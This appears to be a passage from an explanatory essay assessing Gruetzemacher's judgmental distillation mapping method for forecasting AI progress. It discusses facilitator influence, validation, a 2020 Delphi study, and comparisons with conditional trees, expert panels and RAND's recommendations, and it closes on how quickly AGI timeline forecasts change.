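A simulation can only follow the arrows on the map, so running more draws makes its estimate more precise but doesn't correct for a missing technology. If an unforeseen technology, D, could do the work of A and B together, and had the same four possible dates and was independent of both, the chance that C's requirements are in place by year 10 would be 62.5%. The map without D gives 25%. If there is no D but C also needs an overlooked technology, E, with the same possible dates and independent of A and B, the true chance is 12.5%.

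The choice of experts affects which paths are missing from the map. The 2009 roadmap workshop, where researchers favoured their own designs, had only 13 participants, all chosen because their main research focus was human-level AI. A wider group might have suggested other paths, although the facilitator could still have lost them when combining the answers.

Averaging experts' maps can lose unusual paths. Adigun and colleagues first combine experts' FCMs through a weighted average, entering a zero wherever an expert left out a concept. If only one of seven equally weighted experts draws an arrow, it keeps a seventh of its strength on the combined map. The researchers then adjust the weights for each question, giving more influence to experts whose maps lead to predictions further from the combined map's. This could help preserve an unusual path, but it could equally promote a bad idea. They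 demonstrated the method on seven artificial experts, made by randomly altering a 13-factor map of stroke risk, so we can't learn from this test how often unusual experts are right.

Forecasters would discover a missing path if a technology arrived before its supposed requirements, and a missing requirement if everything on the map was in place but the technology still didn't appear. Until then, the best check is probably to have a second group draw a map without seeing the first. A facilitator can also add an unnamed "other route" to C, ask the experts for its probability, and see how much the forecast date changes.

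### The facilitator's influence

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that facilitators have significant room for their own judgment when they break up the inputs and combine the answers. In the worked example, an expert might say only that "A and B both matter for C". One facilitator might take this to mean that C needs both, and another that either would be enough. The chance that C can start by year 10 is 25% in the first case and 75% in the second, and both facilitators could honestly attribute their figure to the expert.

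A team should catch some of its members' individual quirks, but not the assumptions they share. A more direct test is to give two teams the same answers and compare their maps. It would also help to list every technology and link that a team merged or dropped, with the reason, and to show the experts the finished map before running the simulation.

Gruetzemacher considers heavy reliance on expert opinion one of the method's most obvious weaknesses, but also one of its greatest strengths. Data alone can't forecast something without precedent, which is why he combines it with judgment. He says someone could revise the method to depend less on judgment, but he is unsure whether that would be desirable.

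That is a reasonable defence of asking experts about technologies with no track record, but it doesn't justify letting the facilitator decide the simulation rule or how the inputs depend on each other. A forecaster can write both down before the first interview, and other people can then rerun the map with different choices.

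## Evidence, reception and comparison with other methods

Gruetzemacher ended his 2019 article with a plan to test the framework. A team would build a limited map that included calibration targets, which are events that resolve within one to three years. The team would then compare the accuracy of its forecasts with that of existing methods. Good early results would justify paying for a full-scale version. He also suggested testing parts of the framework separately, or trying JDM in another field where results might come sooner.

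Gruetzemacher wanted the map's benefits for planning to count in its evaluation, even if it proved no more accurate than existing methods. That is reasonable for a planning tool, but it makes it hard to show that the framework has failed. A sponsor would need to decide in advance which results would count as failure.

The new part of JDM would also be hard to test in the pilot. Most technologies that could arrive within three years are input nodes, whose dates don't come from the simulation. A good score might therefore only show that people forecast the inputs well. A fairer test would include some higher-order nodes that resolve during the trial and have a second group of experts date the same nodes without seeing the map.

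A small map also provides few results to score. Suppose ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. One method correctly gives each event 70%, while a cruder one gives each 50%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The cruder method scores 0.25 on every event. The better one scores 0.09 when an event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so it scores better overall only if at least seven of the ten events happen. There is a 65% chance of that, a 20% chance of a tie, and a 15% chance that the cruder method scores better.

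### Did anyone run the test?

Nobody seems to have published results from such a pilot. In 2019 Gruetzemacher wrote that work towards validation was under way, but two documents from the following summer seem to differ on how far it had got. According to the abstract of his dissertation, dated July 2020, he had "developed and demonstrated" two new scenario mapping techniques, presumably JDM and the modified workshop for mapping paths to AGI. The abstract also describes the study as the first known demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any context. A month later, in their research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended studies to verify his framework and a similar proposal by another researcher, because the techniques had "yet to be demonstrated in practice".

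The two statements may be compatible. A doctoral student can demonstrate a technique by working through its steps with a few experts, while "in practice" may mean producing forecasts for someone who needs them. The abstract mentions forecasts from two of the demonstrated techniques without naming them. The 2018 survey was probably one, and it isn't clear whether JDM was the other. The dissertation came too early to report the full test, since a three-year pilot that began when the 2019 article appeared would have ended in 2022.

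### The 2020 Delphi study

The research agenda contains some evidence about what other forecasters thought of combining methods. The team invited 32 experts, mostly with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, they answered open questions about which problems and methods researchers should prioritise. Four facilitators merged similar answers into lists and sent the lists back for comment. Then 12 of the 15 experts rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

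Hybrid methods, which combine statistics and judgment, received the highest importance score of the 29 methods. The table compares them with several methods the framework uses and with forecasting tournaments.

| Method | Importance | Number of importance ratings | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 6 | 4.40 |
| Expert adjustment | 3.80 | 5 | 4.60 |
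| Delphi | 3.69 | 7 | 4.29 |
| Tech mining and similar data science | 3.67 | 6 | 4.00 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 9 | 4.08 |
| Simulation | 3.59 | 8 | 3.50 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 8 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 8 | 3.93 |
| Average of all methods | 3.64 | | 3.88 |

This is encouraging for hybrid methods in general but weak support for JDM. The experts rated a category that would include simply asking an expert to correct a trend line. They were also judging what deserves attention, and a method can be important to study because nobody knows whether it works. They rated hybrid methods slightly below average for feasibility.

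The ratings are also uncertain. Only half of the 12 experts who completed the scoring rated the importance of hybrid methods, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell why people skipped items. Hybrid methods scored 0.45 points higher than extrapolation, a difference about the size of its standard error if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent. The gap between hybrid methods and tournaments is harder to attribute to chance. However, practitioners seemed to be overrepresented among the participants, and a different group might have ranked the methods differently.

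Gruetzemacher was also the first author of the agenda, which recommends his 2019 article as a starting point for work on hybrid methods. The study is therefore not an independent assessment of his proposal, though this doesn't mean that he influenced the scores.

The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a score of 4.62. They rated how effective long-term forecasting can be as the least feasible question to answer, at 2.13. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested some ways to begin that would take few resources. One was to forecast scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset. This would resemble a small JDM map, with two inputs and one outcome that depends on them, and it would give an answer within months. Another was to run a Delphi study with doctoral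 students in AI, using questions already posted on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and compare the results.

They proposed using students because few people are expert enough to forecast advanced AI, and inexperienced researchers could tire these experts out and make them less willing to help with later studies. A full JDM process would make heavy demands on this small group, since it needs many experts year after year.

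### Reception

Most of the visible interest in the framework comes from Gruetzemacher's own later work. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone encouraged futures researchers to combine scenario mapping with Delphi. Independent applications of judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) are hard to find, and so are detailed criticisms. This is little evidence of whether the method works, because other researchers had good reasons to choose something simpler. JDM is resource-intensive, its most interesting forecasts take years to resolve, and the 2019 article does not explain part of the simulation.

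Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey has been easier for others to use than his 2019 article. Researchers running a new survey can compare its forecast dates with those from 2018, but the 2019 article contains no real forecasts to compare. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023, lists the 2018 survey among the earlier expert surveys it complements.

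The argument for combining methods has received more support than JDM itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and reached a position close to Gruetzemacher's. They advise governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive, and to integrate forecasting with scenario planning. The review synthesizes existing work, and language models drafted most of the text for the researchers to check and revise. It supports the framework's aims but does not test its method.

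Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, which a JDM map doesn't provide. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. Gruetzemacher leaves political choices to the planning stage, after the simulation has produced its dates. To produce these forecasts, a facilitator would have to simulate the map more than once, for example with and without a large public investment in computing.

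### Methods with similar aims

The 2020 agenda mentions a similar proposal, the full-inference-cycle tournament, made in 2017 by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the superforecasting tournaments. Such a tournament is meant to cover a whole cycle of reasoning, including the choice of questions as well as the forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered it the only other design that met their criteria for a holistic framework. Its advantage over JDM is that tournaments include scoring, which reveals weak forecasters. But participants can score well without agreeing on how technologies depend on each other, which a JDM map is supposed to show.

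The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, on which Gruetzemacher collaborated, emphasized the map more. The map's points include disputed questions as well as developments. For instance, an estimate of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive might depend on whether better hardware drives most progress in algorithms. Two people who disagree about the date can use the map to find the question behind their disagreement. JDM would tend to hide this disagreement, because the facilitator combines the experts' answers before simulating the dates. However, many of the disputed questions are difficult to score because there is no date on which anyone could settle them.

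The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded, has developed a way to choose forecasting questions that is probably the closest method to JDM. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about risks from AI and produced 75 questions. Each expert's conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of a later event depends on the outcomes of earlier ones.

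Suppose an expert gives an AI milestone, A, a 50% chance of happening by 2030. The expert would put the chance of a later event, C, at 60% if A happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert's current forecast for C must then be 40%, halfway between the two. Learning whether A happens would move that forecast up or down by 20 points, so A is useful to watch. Another milestone might move it by only one point, and a forecaster with limited expert time could drop that milestone.

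JDM could borrow this approach. Experts would state how much the arrival of one technology changes the chances of another, which would remove the need to guess what an arrow of strength 0.75 means for a date. The early milestones could also serve as calibration targets. However, the experts might have to answer many more questions. If a technology depends on three earlier ones, each of which may or may not have arrived, an expert has to consider eight combinations, and if it depends on six, there are 64.

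The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a large group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer repeated surveys over three years. As Gruetzemacher's pilot was meant to do, the panel collects forecasts on near-term events that anyone can check when the date arrives, but it doesn't produce a technology map.

Large panels also have problems. In one question, members predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the institute initially reported their answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after readers objected. JDM involves many steps between interview and map, so a facilitator has many more chances to make this sort of mistake, and fewer outsiders would see the original questions.

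| Method | Who supplies the probabilities? | Explicit map? | Are forecasts scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDM | Experts or other forecasters for the inputs, simulation for the rest | Yes, of technologies | Proposed, with no published results |
| Full-inference-cycle tournaments | Tournament participants | Not required | Yes, by design |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | People who answer the map's questions | Yes, of disputed questions and developments | Difficult for many questions |
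| Conditional trees | Experts and superforecasters | Yes, one tree per person | Possible for the near-term questions |
| Expert panel | Experts, superforecasters and the public | No | Yes, when questions resolve |
| RAND's recommendations | A mixture of surveys, markets and models | No, separate scenarios | Recommended |

A team that wants to know how accurate its forecasters are should probably start with a panel or tournament. JDM and conditional trees are more useful when the team needs to know which developments lead to which others. The methods can be combined fairly easily, because panel forecasts could supply the input dates for a JDM map. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones and more support for platforms such as Metaculus.

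### How far apart current forecasts are

The inputs to a JDM map in 2026 would vary a great deal depending on whom the facilitator asked. In April and May, a panel of experts and superforecasters forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

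The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects a narrower milestone much sooner. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as the median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. That is about 20 years earlier than the panel's date, but some of the gap comes from the panel's broader question, which covered every mainly non-physical occupation. A facilitator would have to ask both groups about the same milestone to measure how much they disagree.

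In the same survey, the panel also answered questions about the nearer future. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the longest tasks AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. This question is useful for checking calibration because it resolves quickly, but the forecasts are too close together for the result to reveal much about which group is right about the later dates.

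Some of the disagreement in any survey comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible by fixed dates. Researchers asked the first question put a 50% chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked the second. A JDM facilitator could therefore double the expected wait for an input node just by changing the form of the question. Asking half of the experts each way would at least reveal the problem.

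### What fast-moving forecasts mean for a yearly cycle

Gruetzemacher thought one round a year might be realistic, and for some periods this would be more than enough. In the surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

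Individual forecasters have changed their minds even faster. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the AI Futures Project published its forecasting model. His colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. The group's next update moved its dates only slightly earlier.

A JDM map could easily become outdated. If a facilitator interviewed experts in January, published the map in June and replaced it the following June, planners would by then be relying on interviews 17 months old. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They mention the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, which needed two extra updates in late 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for its annual schedule.

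Frequent updates also have a drawback, since they can reflect noise as well as new evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Each change may have been a sensible response to the evidence at the time, but a ministry that rewrote its plans after each one would have wasted a lot of work.

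A compromise would be to review the map's structure once a year and update its input dates every quarter. Experts' views on whether one technology requires another should change more slowly than their views on dates, and rerunning the simulation takes little effort. The facilitator could also agree on events that trigger an early review. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would suit a JDM map: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

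Language models might also shorten the round by helping to break up the inputs and summarise interviews. But RAND researchers found that the models' drafts sometimes cited papers that didn't exist, mixed up distinct concepts or overstated how confident a source was. In JDM, "B would probably help" could become "C requires B", so the experts would still need to check the map before anyone ran the simulation.
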